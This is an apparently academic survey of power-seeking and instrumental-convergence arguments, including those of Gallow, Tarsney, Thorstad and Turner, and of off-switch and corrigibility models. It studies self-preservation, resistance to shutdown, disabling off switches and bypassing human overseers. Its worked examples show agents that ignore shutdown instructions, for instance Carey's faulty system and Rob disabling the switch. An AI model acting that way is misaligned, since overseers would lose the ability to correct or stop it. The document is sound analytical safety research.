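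A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that preserves the resources the agent puts in and at some point yields new ones. Solar panels are an example, because they take energy to make but later pay it back. Suppose a robot cares about the state of a house and is completely indifferent to the wood next door. It has an axe that it isn't using, and it can cut timber without wearing the axe out. The theorems, which Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, restates, cover three cases:

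- Adding the cheap lunch to an optimal plan for the house leaves that plan optimal.
- If the timber allows a better result in the house than the robot could achieve without taking anything from the wood, every optimal plan takes some resources from the wood.
- If the robot does care about the wood, but the difference between its best and worst states is worth at most 5, every optimal plan still takes resources from it when the timber would add more than 5 to the value of the house.

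The model therefore predicts that an agent will acquire resources, including from places it doesn't care about, and will trade with others only as long as trading gains it more than taking what they have. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't find these results surprising. They aimed to state an informal argument precisely enough to identify its assumptions.

The model makes the important assumption that collecting resources, unlike the student's trade school, never delays anything else. The robot can cut timber and clean the house in the same step, and because only the final state counts, it loses nothing by taking longer. Spare timber is also never a burden. A robot might leave the wood alone if it had a deadline and could do only one task at a time, or if its utility depended on its history and it cared about never having cut down a tree.

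Where an agent moves resources depends on what it values. In one of Benson-Tilsen and Soares' examples, regions contain bits, and the agent cares about the number of 1s in each region, with a different weight for each. It can destroy a 1 anywhere to gain a unit of energy, and use it to turn a 0 into a 1 somewhere else. Suppose the region where humans live has three 1s and a weight of 1, and another region has three 0s and a weight of 2. Leaving the humans alone is worth 3, but destroying all their 1s to fill the other region is worth 6, so the agent does that even though it gives some weight to the human region. Thorstad objects that designers could give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. An observer who doesn't know the weights can predict that the agent will want resources, but not which regions it will take them from.

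### A few variables with distant effects

John Wentworth, in a review of Turner's work, suggested explaining instrumental goals by the structure of the world. An MDP treats the state of the world as a single object, so it can't represent that some parts affect more of the world than others do. Wentworth would instead use a network of variables, with links showing which ones affect which.

Wentworth's example is a strategy game in which players build and destroy units and buildings. The exact position of each building matters for a while, but over a long period players with enough resources can create, move or destroy almost anything, so the distant future of the game depends mainly on a few resource counts. Wentworth proposes that this is true more generally. An agent can control many nearby variables, but only a handful of them (or some summary of them) affect anything far away, so agents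 with different distant goals will compete for control of the same few variables.

Suppose a workshop has ten batteries, each charged or flat, and next year's production depends only on how many are charged. There are 1,024 possible arrangements of the batteries but only 11 possible totals for the number charged. An agent that cares about next year's paperclips and one that cares about next year's diamonds both have a reason to control the total, but neither has a reason to care which batteries are charged. If an agent can always leave spare charge unused, both will want a high total. If too much charge could start a fire, they might want different totals and still compete for control.

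Wentworth's proposal predicts *which* resources agents will seek, and a count of states can't do that unless someone has already described the world in detail. But he offered it as a research direction, without a theorem, and it requires the agent to care about something distant. Turner welcomed the proposal but added that an agent whose utility is the same whatever happens has no reason to control the batteries, and that the same is probably true of some less trivial goals. One example is the agent that cares only about which button it presses today.

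### Exact values and the form of the reward

The three-day candy game has 16 histories if button presses count. An observer who learns the 16 exact rewards, but not which history each belongs to, can still say only that the other shop is best half the time. Making the highest reward a thousand times larger wouldn't change that. If the observer instead learns that the reward ignores the buttons and depends only on the sequence of treats, the share rises to 8/9, even though the observer knows none of the rewards. If the observer also learns that the treats' rewards add up from day to day, the share falls to 2/3.

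Knowing something about the form of a reward can therefore help more in predicting instrumental goals than knowing its exact values. But it doesn't replace knowing what the agent likes best. An observer who learns that candy has the highest reward can predict that the agent will go to the candy shop, whichever of these descriptions is right.

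## Whether ignorance of an agent's goals supports predictions about its means

An observer can know that waiting is best for most reward functions in the candy game and still know nothing about the reward of the one agent in front of them. People who predict the behaviour of future AI systems usually bridge that gap with a short argument:

1. We don't know the agent's terminal goal.
2. Most possible goals favour some means X, such as staying in operation.
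3. So the agent will probably pursue X.

"Favour" in step 2 can mean that having X would help, or that pursuing X is the agent's best choice even after accounting for the drawbacks. Step 3 also treats a share of possible goals as the probability that an actual agent has one of them, which isn't generally safe. For example, a page from a library book probably makes sense, even though most ways of arranging the letters on a page don't.

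### Having something and going after it

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses himself as an example. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his aims, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take and he might well fail. This is the difference between Thorstad's Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Gallow thinks people overlook this difference when they say that an AI system "will be incentivised" to acquire resources. They defend the easy claim that resources would be useful to the system, then draw conclusions from the harder claim that it would be rational for the system to pursue them.

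Some people replied to Gallow that a superintelligent agent could get resources at so little cost that the gap would close. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is already assuming something about the agent's desires. That seems about half right, because how long an agent needs to build a better computer depends on its abilities, but how much it minds the delay depends on its goals. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse by stopping to develop new technology.

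Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, restates Bostrom's argument. The first premise is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals. The second is that acquiring extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal. The conclusion is that almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire them. John Rawls used the same pattern of reasoning to argue for principles of justice, starting from the claim that there are "primary goods" that people would want whatever their idea of a good life.

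Sharadin accepts the first premise but doubts the second, because it depends on what "promotes" means. He considers two accounts from the literature, one based on probability and the other on fit, and argues that neither supports the premise. Even if the second premise is true, the argument shows only that the agent has a reason to act, not that it will. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, but may leave it closed because both hands are full.

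Predictions of disaster require a stronger claim than Goal Pursuit. Thorstad calls it *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Agents can pursue things to a much lesser degree. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he hopes his employer will pay him every month, and very few people seek control over everyone else.

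Thorstad says the argument needs agents that care far too little about disempowering people, or that value something else so much that a feasible amount of it would outweigh the harm. Assuming only that the agent's goals are misaligned isn't enough, because an agent that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is also misaligned.

Power doesn't always come at someone else's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but each is so deferential that they would go along with any other suggestion. Each can get any pizza with certainty, so each has absolute power over the order. When people want different things and won't give way, power comes at least partly at others' expense.

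### Desires drawn at random

Gallow's main contribution is to test step 2 directly, taking drawbacks into account. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks what an observer who knows nothing about its desires should expect it to choose.

A *world*, in his model, is a complete way things might turn out, including all of history. The number D(W) measures how well a world W satisfies Sia's desires, and P_A(W) is the probability of W if Sia performs an act A. The expected utility of A is the sum of D(W) × P_A(W) over all worlds, and Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

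The observer treats the numbers D(W) as random, under three conditions:

- Every world has the same expected desirability, μ.
- A world is as likely to be a given amount above μ as the same amount below it.
- Learning how much Sia desires some worlds tells the observer nothing about the others.

Gallow counts an act as convergent if Sia chooses it with a probability above 1/n, where n is the number of available acts. This threshold is low, since in a choice among ten acts, one with an 11% chance of being chosen would count as convergent.

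Gallow also assumes that no world can result from two different acts, because each world includes a record of what Sia did. He calls this a *grand-world* decision, whereas in a *small-world* decision the same world could follow from different acts. The button log made the same difference in the extended candy game. Gallow prefers grand worlds because a machine that loves calculating the digits of π might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to use people's atoms for something else. In a grand-world decision, each act is uniquely best under infinitely many possible desires.

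Given two acts, A and B, Sia is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, however elaborate the acts are and whatever they might lead to. This is because any set of desires can be reflected around the average, μ, so that a world valued at 3 above it is instead valued at 3 below. The reflected desires are as likely as the originals, and they reverse Sia's preference between the two acts.

Reflection also turns the best act into the worst, so it doesn't show that three acts are equally likely to be best. Suppose Sia can take candy, take chocolate, or take a parcel that is equally likely to contain either of two other treats. If the desirability of every world is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, candy and chocolate each have a 34.8% chance of being best, and the parcel has a 30.4% chance. The parcel's chance is lower because its expected utility is the average of two draws,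 which is less likely to be extreme than a single draw.

Gallow proves more generally that when desires come from a normal distribution in this way, an act becomes more likely to be chosen as the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities rises. This value is 1 for a guaranteed outcome and about 0.71 for the parcel, so Sia has a *bias towards leaving less to chance*. The bias has a limit. If the parcel could contain any of thousands of treats, its expected utility would almost always be close to μ. It would then be best only when candy and chocolate both fell below μ, which happens a quarter of the time. Gallow shows that in a grand-world decision with n acts, each act has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

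### Choices that lead to further choices

Instrumental goals matter mostly when one choice affects later ones, and philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle such sequences of choices. A *resolute* agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. A *sophisticated* agent works out what it will want to do later and takes that into account when choosing.

Gallow illustrates the difference with an agent that wants only paperclips. A predictor who is never wrong has already given the agent 100 paperclips if and only if the predictor foresaw that the agent would hand one back at the second step. At the first step, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. Suppose the agent prefers whichever act would be the best news about its situation. Once it hears the prediction, keeping that paperclip will look better, and the predictor will have foreseen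 this. A sophisticated agent therefore gives up the 90 to stay ignorant, hands one back and ends up with 9. A resolute agent gives up nothing at the first step, hands one back as planned and ends up with 99.

The difference matters less in a game that Gallow calls *Take or Wait?* Each day offers a new prize, and the game ends when Sia takes one. With ten prizes, only one plan takes the first prize, and the other nine begin by waiting. If Sia's desires for the prizes come independently from the same normal distribution, each plan is equally likely to be best, so a resolute Sia waits on the first day with a probability of 90%. A sophisticated Sia compares the first prize with the best of the nine later ones, and it also waits with a probability of 90%. This is a *bias towards choices that allow more choices later*. With three prizes, the probability is 2/3, as in the candy game.

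The remaining bias Gallow finds is towards *preserving desires*. Suppose Sia will end up with prize a or prize b, and can first let someone change its desires so that it will certainly choose a. If worlds are also distinguished by whether the change happened, three are possible: Sia keeps its desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. Sia keeps its desires if it prefers at least one of the first two worlds to the third, which has a probability of 2/3 if the values it assigns to the three worlds are drawn from the same distribution. Sia has an extra option if it keeps its desires, just like an agent that waits for the chocolate or the hug.

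This too depends on the decision. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to press the left button as often as possible. Pressing that button changes its goal to pressing the right button, and pressing the right button changes it back. The agent could keep its original goal only by pressing the right button forever, and so never acting on that goal.

Apart from desire preservation, Gallow finds no general bias towards the items on Bostrom's list: survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Some may conflict with the bias towards leaving less to chance. If Sia makes itself cleverer, it can't easily foresee what its cleverer self will choose. If it is a new and disruptive presence in the world, the future may be more predictable without it.

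His example about survival is Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round with a 1-in-6 chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. More plans begin with a round of roulette than with the safe option. With at most two rounds and desires drawn from the same normal distribution, a resolute Sia has about a 64% chance of playing at least once. This is slightly below 2/3, the share of the three plans that include roulette, because those plans leave more to chance.

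The example works because the safe option ends the game. In most situations it is death that leaves an agent with no more choices, so the same bias favours survival. Predicting self-preservation from this model therefore requires knowing what Sia could do if it survived. Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face, so he can't say how often Sia would choose to survive.

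He is equally doubtful that these biases point towards human extinction. Eliminating people might remove a threat to Sia's future choices, but other agents also give Sia decisions to make. A plan to eliminate people would depend on how they responded, so it might leave a great deal to chance. A bias can also be too small to make an outcome likely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

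### Single plans and sets of plans

Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* on an online forum in 2023. A commenter objected that it left out actions that improve an agent's later position. The commenter proposed an environment with a million steps, where technology and resources give an agent more control over later events, and expected most agents with random goals to acquire them early.

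Gallow replied that a resolute Sia is still as likely to prefer one plan to another as the reverse, and that two of the biases he had identified have opposite effects in such an environment. If better technology opens up more choices, Sia is more likely to pursue it because more plans begin with it, but less likely to the extent that those plans are less predictable, as they may be. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

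The commenter answered that instrumental convergence is a claim about a large set of plans and the first step they share, so the even split between two plans isn't relevant. A plan that builds better technology first and uses it for the remaining 999,999 steps may be no more likely to beat a particular rival plan than to lose to it, yet nearly all of the *best* plans could begin by building the technology. The commenter added that one could design an environment in which neither bias applies, by removing all uncertainty and having technology make each later action more powerful without adding to the number of actions.

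In a small example, a dial starts at 0 and Sia makes three moves in a row. On the first, it can turn the dial up by 1, turn it down by 1 or build a lever. On each of the other two, it turns the dial up or down, by 10 if it has the lever and by 1 if it doesn't. Each first move can lead to four sequences, so there are twelve in all. If Sia's desire for each sequence is drawn independently from the same distribution, the probability that its most desired sequence includes building the lever is 4/12. This equals 1/n, where n is the number of options for the first move, so building the lever isn't convergent by Gallow's test.

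Now suppose Sia cares only about the final reading and wants it to be either as high or as low as possible. The lever is best in both cases, because it lets Sia reach 20 or −20 instead of 3 or −3. If Sia wants the dial to read 1, the lever is useless.

The commenter's objection therefore succeeds if similar outcomes tend to have similar value and Sia wants to change something a lot. Gallow rules out the first condition by making the desires independent. Several other commenters on the draft also attacked this assumption, and they seem right about most goals people can think of. An agent that would be delighted with 1,000 paperclips is unlikely to be indifferent to 1,001. But an observer who relies on this is no longer ignorant of the agent's desires, because the observer is using information about their form, as is someone who assumes that the candy agent ignores the buttons.

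### Tarsney's rankings of power

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power is a convergent goal, and tries to specify when it is one. An agent in his model moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite set of outcomes. Each strategy produces a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to each outcome. A position in the tree gives an agent more power if it makes a larger set of lotteries available.

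His random agent maximises expected utility, and he assumes little about where its utilities come from. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must give an equally likely set of utilities, no range of possible utilities is ruled out, and the agent is almost certain not to value every outcome equally. He doesn't require the utilities to be independent. He then asks how likely such an agent is to choose the higher-ranked of two positions, and distinguishes three grades of convergence:

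- **weak**, if it is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the other
- **strict**, if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position
- **absolute**, if it chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1

A ranking has to pass for every distribution of utilities that meets his conditions. He tests four ways for one set of lotteries to be larger than another:

| The larger set contains | Highest grade it reaches |
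|---|---|
| The smaller set, and more besides | Strict |
| The smaller set, with room to spare in every direction | Absolute |
| A copy of the smaller set with some outcomes swapped, and more besides | Weak |
| Such a copy, with room to spare in every direction | Strict |

An agent described in the second row can always take the best lottery from the smaller set and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so it strictly prefers the larger set, whatever its goals are.

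The third row fails to reach the strict grade because adding a lottery to a position may not change which agents choose it. Suppose the first position offers one lottery, with a 1/2 chance of candy, 1/3 of chocolate and 1/6 of a hug. The second position offers two lotteries, one with a 1/3 chance of candy and 1/2 of chocolate, and another with a 1/6 chance of candy and 2/3 of chocolate. Both leave a 1/6 chance of a hug. The second position therefore contains a copy of the first, with candy and chocolate swapped, plus an extra lottery. But agents that prefer candy to chocolate still choose the first position and agents with the opposite preference choose the second, so half of random agents choose each.

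These results support several instrumental goals that Gallow couldn't find. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, so survival gives an agent at least as much power if it could get that same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Free information never shrinks the set of lotteries available to an agent, because the agent can ignore it. Money, energy or computing power may enlarge the set in every direction, although Tarsney says this is quite idealised.

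The two philosophers disagree mainly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney lets the same outcome follow from survival or destruction, so in Gallow's terms he is studying small-world decisions. If the agent also cares about whether it survives, "alive and doing nothing" is no longer the same outcome as "destroyed", and neither the set of outcomes that can follow survival nor the set that can follow destruction contains the other. Tarsney acknowledges that an agent might be so averse to seeking power that no goal would be absolutely convergent. But he suspects that an observer who knows nothing about the agent should think an attraction to power just as likely, which could leave the strict grade intact.

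An agent may also be willing to take risks for power. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, an agent values its present position at 0.5 and a more powerful one at 0.8. It would accept up to a 37.5% risk of the worst outcome to reach the more powerful position, because a 62.5% chance of 0.8 is worth 0.5. An agent with different values might refuse the same risk, so ranking positions by power doesn't show how much risk a particular agent would accept for more power.

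Many positions can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate any one of them, after which the other nine are equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4, which leaves 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is fully satisfied with anything except one disaster prefers the first position, where it can get an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/4 instead of 1/9.

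Tarsney uses this case to prove that no complete ranking of positions can predict the choices of random agents under his conditions. An observer can predict this choice without knowing which outcome is the disaster or the prize, but has to know whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

Predictions improve when an agent has a good chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every expected utility maximiser values absolute power at least as highly as any other position, because it guarantees the agent's favourite outcome, whatever that is. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Agents that are easy to please and agents that are hard to please therefore both want such power, but they differ in how much they would risk for it. If near-absolute power is worth 0.99 and failure is worth 0, an agent that can otherwise expect 0.3 would try for it with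 a one-in-three chance of success. An agent that can otherwise expect 0.9 would need a chance of about 91%.

Tarsney's results are most useful to someone who expects a single AI system to be far more capable than everyone else. If future systems have to live among many rivals, as the most powerful people do now, seeking power will usually be risky and require them to give up other things they want. He thinks instrumental convergence may then predict relatively little about what they do.

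### Does a rational agent have to keep its goals?

Tarsney assumes that his agents are certain their utilities won't change. Gallow lets Sia choose whether to change its desires, and finds a bias towards keeping them. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

Suppose a robot has the goal of getting chocolate on Tuesday but abandons it on Monday. On Tuesday it does nothing to get chocolate, but it no longer wants any. Southan and colleagues say that dropping a goal in this way is not a failure to take a required means to a goal the agent has. They distinguish *means-rationality*, finding suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing ends for good reasons. An agent might have good reasons to keep its goal, but the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed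 to rest on means-rationality alone.

The difficulty is that on Monday, when the robot decides whether to abandon its goal of having chocolate on Tuesday, it still has that goal and can foresee that it will go without chocolate if it abandons it. In Gallow's model, Sia's present desires rank whole histories, including what happens after the desires change, so if nothing else is at stake, dropping the goal has a worse expected result than keeping it.

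The argument is stronger against the assumption behind that model. An agent could instead judge each moment by whatever goal it will have at that moment. Such a robot wouldn't mind having no chocolate on Tuesday if it won't want any by then, and it might even welcome a change to a goal that is easier to satisfy. Whether an AI system will protect its goals therefore depends on how it evaluates futures in which its goals are different. An observer can't learn that just from knowing that the system is good at finding means to its ends.

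### Counting goals and estimating probabilities

Even if an observer has counted correctly and included every drawback, the count covers possible goals, and an actual agent has only one of them. The agent in Thorstad's example, which values shutdown most, acts on its own values and not on permutations of them. Thorstad considers that a defender of the counting argument might reply that the agent was perhaps lucky. On this view, slightly different training could easily have given it one of the many permutations that lead an agent to avoid shutdown, so if people train a lot of such agents, many of them will avoid it.

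Thorstad replies with another example about himself. When he sees an old lady at the roadside, he values helping her cross at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Helping has the highest value in only a quarter of the permutations of these numbers, and adding more possible crimes would lower that share further. But having more crimes to choose from doesn't make him much more likely to commit one. He might have had other values with different parents and a different upbringing, but he thinks it isn't mere luck that he doesn't prefer robbery.

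This is a good objection to inferring probabilities from a count. It gives less reason for confidence about AI systems, because it leaves open whether training will do for them what genes and upbringing did for Thorstad. He thinks a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect training to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That is a claim about what systems learn, and he acknowledges that Turner and colleagues' model doesn't represent learning or training. A defender of the counting argument can reply that designers try to specify good rewards but may find it hard, and that a count is a reasonable guide to what happens when they fail.

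The candy game can include both possibilities. Suppose the designers want an agent that takes the candy straight away. With probability q they succeed. Otherwise, the agent gets a random reward function, with rewards drawn independently from the same distribution. If the agent is far-sighted and there are N treats to choose from after waiting, it waits with probability

(1 − q) × N/(N + 1)

| Chance that the designers succeed (q) | N = 2 | N = 9 | N = 999 |
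|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 45% | just under 50% |
| 0.9 | 6.7% | 9% | just under 10% |

The top row shows the counting argument on its own. When q = 0.9, up to 99.9% of reward functions favour waiting, but the probability that the agent waits never exceeds 10%. If q is at least one half, adding treats can never make waiting more likely than not.

The formula assumes that a failed design produces a random reward, but real mistakes are rarely random. Thorstad mentions an agent trained to open chests with keys that also came to value the keys themselves, a wrong goal but one closely related to the right one. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. In the candy game, small errors in the rewards for the chocolate and the hug might leave candy in first place, and the agent would then almost never wait, while errors that reward variety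 could make it wait nearly every time. A commenter on Gallow's draft argued more generally that the only non-arbitrary way to weight possible goals is by how often actual training produces them.

Success can also raise the probability of waiting. If the designers want an agent that gets chocolate, the agent waits whenever they succeed, and it may also wait when they fail. With q = 0.9 and N = 2, the probability of waiting is then 96.7%. Many useful jobs are like this, since a robot usually has to keep running to do them. An observer who knows the job can predict that the robot will keep running without counting any other goals.

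People who share Thorstad's doubts can therefore reject the step from "most goals favour X" to "this agent will probably pursue X". But they can't conclude that the risk is negligible without evidence that q is high or that failures seldom lead to X. People who worry about power-seeking also need evidence about q and about how often failures lead to X, but they don't have to show that power-seeking is likely. Tarsney says a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Much smaller chances could be too high if the result were a catastrophe, though counting the goals that favour X doesn't show that it would be.

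The number of agents also matters. If 20 agents each have an independent 6.7% chance of waiting, there is about a 75% chance that at least one of them waits. If all 20 come from the same training run and share the same goal, that chance stays at 6.7%, but all 20 would wait if any did.

For a well-designed candy seeker, information about q helps predict waiting more than a longer list of options does. Raising N from 2 to 999 increases the probability of waiting from 6.7% to almost 10%, while keeping N at 2 and lowering q from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles it to 13.3%.

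## Agents that are unsure of their own reward

The candy seeker always knows its own reward, even when the observer has to guess it. An agent that doesn't know its own reward, such as the household robot whose reward depends on a list locked in a drawer, has different instrumental goals.

### Two tins of stain

Suppose this robot has to finish an old oak table, and it has one tin of dark stain and one of light. It can't remove either stain once applied. The finish the family wants is worth +10, the other is worth −10, and a bare table is worth 0. The family is out, and waiting to ask them lowers the reward by 1.

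If the robot thinks both finishes are equally likely to be right, staining the table now is worth 0 on average, whichever stain it uses. Waiting is worth 9, because the robot will then get the finish right. If it thinks the family wants dark with probability p, using the dark stain now is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. This exceeds 9 when p is above 0.95, so a robot that is more than 95% sure doesn't wait.

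| Probability that dark is right | Stain it dark now | Wait and ask | Most the robot would pay for the answer | Value of having the light tin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 95% | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last two columns show two subgoals that come from the robot's uncertainty. The robot tries to learn about the reward, and it keeps its options open by looking after a tin it may never use. A robot that is certain the family wants dark could throw the light tin away. Both subgoals weaken as the robot becomes more certain.

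Uncertainty has this effect only if the robot can expect to learn more. If a robot that is 80% sure the family wants the dark stain could never find out more, it would use that stain at once, and the light tin would be worth nothing to it. *The Off-Switch Game* makes the general point that, in an MDP, an agent that can't learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if its reward were the average of the possibilities.

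An observer who doesn't know which finish the family wants can therefore still predict that the robot will wait, given how sure the robot is, what would be lost by waiting and whether the family will give a useful answer.

A robot can't put off all its work until it has learned everything, though. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) point out that nobody would be pleased with a domestic robot that refused to bake a cake until it learned how to paint the walls. A robot has to earn what reward it can now, while learning more and preserving its ability to act on what it learns.

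*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies similar reasoning to conversational assistants. It builds on *assistance games*, in which a person and a machine share a reward that only the person knows. The reward is lower when the user has to read questions, write answers or deal with the wrong help. The usual training on human ratings of single responses, according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), instead discourages assistants from asking clarifying questions. *AssistanceZero* also shows that deep reinforcement learning can solve complex assistance games, although researchers had considered planning under uncertainty about the reward computationally intractable.

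### The off-switch game

An agent can also learn about its reward from being switched off. In the off-switch game, the robot's only aim is to get the best result for the human, but it doesn't know U, the value of its plan to the human. It can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or wait and let the human decide which of the two happens.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses an example from Russell in which an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with equal probability. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Asking is worth 8 more because Rob avoids a 40% chance of a bad booking, which would be worth −20 to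 Alice on average.

If the human always judges correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the robot's other choices, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. This holds even when the robot is fairly confident that the plan is good. For example, if Rob thinks the value is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth 40 on average and waiting is worth 40.5.

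The confident Rob has little to gain from asking, so a small chance of error by Alice matters more. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, regardless of the stakes. In the first case, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, and Rob should ask unless she errs more than about 31% of the time. In the second case, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob should ask unless she errs more than about 1.2% of the time.

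*The Off-Switch Game* considers people who are more likely to err when little is at stake. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows a plan of value U. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its best alternative is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

where π′ is the slope of π, and a correction means that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's choices respond strongly to the plan's value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came just as often but at random, like lightning strikes.

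The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. A robot that is completely certain of U has a reason to bypass any human who might make a mistake.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is less sure of its reward than its evidence warrants has a stronger incentive to wait, but it is also less useful, and it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

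### When the agent has learned enough

The main objection to relying on uncertainty is that it disappears as the agent learns. Once Rob knows the hotel is worth exactly 30 to Alice, any chance that she will refuse by mistake gives him a reason not to ask. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

An agent may also resist being switched off before it has finished learning. Suppose Alice errs 10% of the time, so that asking her is worth 15.4. If Rob could instead disable the off switch and then learn her true preferences from old emails, at a cost of 1, that would be worth 17. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that its model excludes this case, because the human's decision is the only source of information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that deference therefore depends on what else the agent can learn from, as well as on how accurate its uncertainty is.

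Defenders of the approach reply that an agent that has really learned what people want should sometimes overrule a mistaken instruction, as the car should with the toddler. They add that full knowledge may be a long way off, and that an agent that initially gave the true reward some probability should make fewer mistakes as it learns. This seems right if the agent started with suitable beliefs, but people want an off switch partly in case it didn't.

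In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives an example in which a programming error makes an AI system ignore human instructions. The system can take a safe action worth 1 to the human, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, which would make the system calculate the risky action's value as 2 or 54. The faulty system doesn't know which of these values applies, but it prefers the risky action either way, so nothing the human says changes its choice, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. On average, this error reduces the value the human receives by 2.5, which is more than the game's maximum value of 2.

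If the designers hard-wire the system to obey a shutdown instruction, the human can get an average of 0.9. But the faulty version avoids the place where it would receive the instruction if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even the working version shut down. Carey also tries compensating the system for the reward it loses by shutting down, but it may still avoid the switch for any small benefit. Carey proposes a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the system has some incentive to keep.

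*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a broader negative result about corrigibility, which roughly means willingness to accept correction. No single reward function whose discounted sum the agent maximises can meet all five of the paper's criteria across environments that include a shutdown action and an action that lets the agent overwrite its own reward.

An agent can also listen to people without deferring to them. Suppose the confident Rob thinks that Alice errs 2% of the time. A refusal from her then has about a 16% chance of being a mistake. Booking gains 45 on average if she is mistaken and loses only 5 if she isn't, so Rob would listen to her refusal and book anyway. The same reasoning could lead him to carry out a climate plan that permanently turned the sky orange. Neth accepts that acting against a refusal can be reasonable if Rob's initial beliefs are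 reasonable, but argues that those beliefs are probably as hard to specify correctly as a reward function.

An AI can even have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational human when each knows something the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system. Only the AI knows which version its code is for. The four combinations are equally likely:

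| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the user should refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. If either the AI or the user could tell the other everything it had observed, the other could safely make all the decisions. But a little more communication, or a better-informed user, can make the AI defer *less* often.

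An agent can stay cautious even as it defers less. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that considers enough of the most probable models of its world to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them. It sometimes lets a mentor act instead, but the probability of this falls to zero as it learns. For a broad class of events, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause one that hasn't happened before, even though its designers never listed those events. The agent must still give the true model some probability at the start, and the exact method is computationally intractable.

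### Attainable utility preservation

Another approach gives the agent a definite reward and makes it cautious on behalf of a designer who may have written the wrong one. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call it attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer adds a set of auxiliary reward functions, which needn't include the right one, and penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue them:

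R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

Here R is the main reward, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest expected discounted reward the agent could get under auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The denominator keeps the result from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

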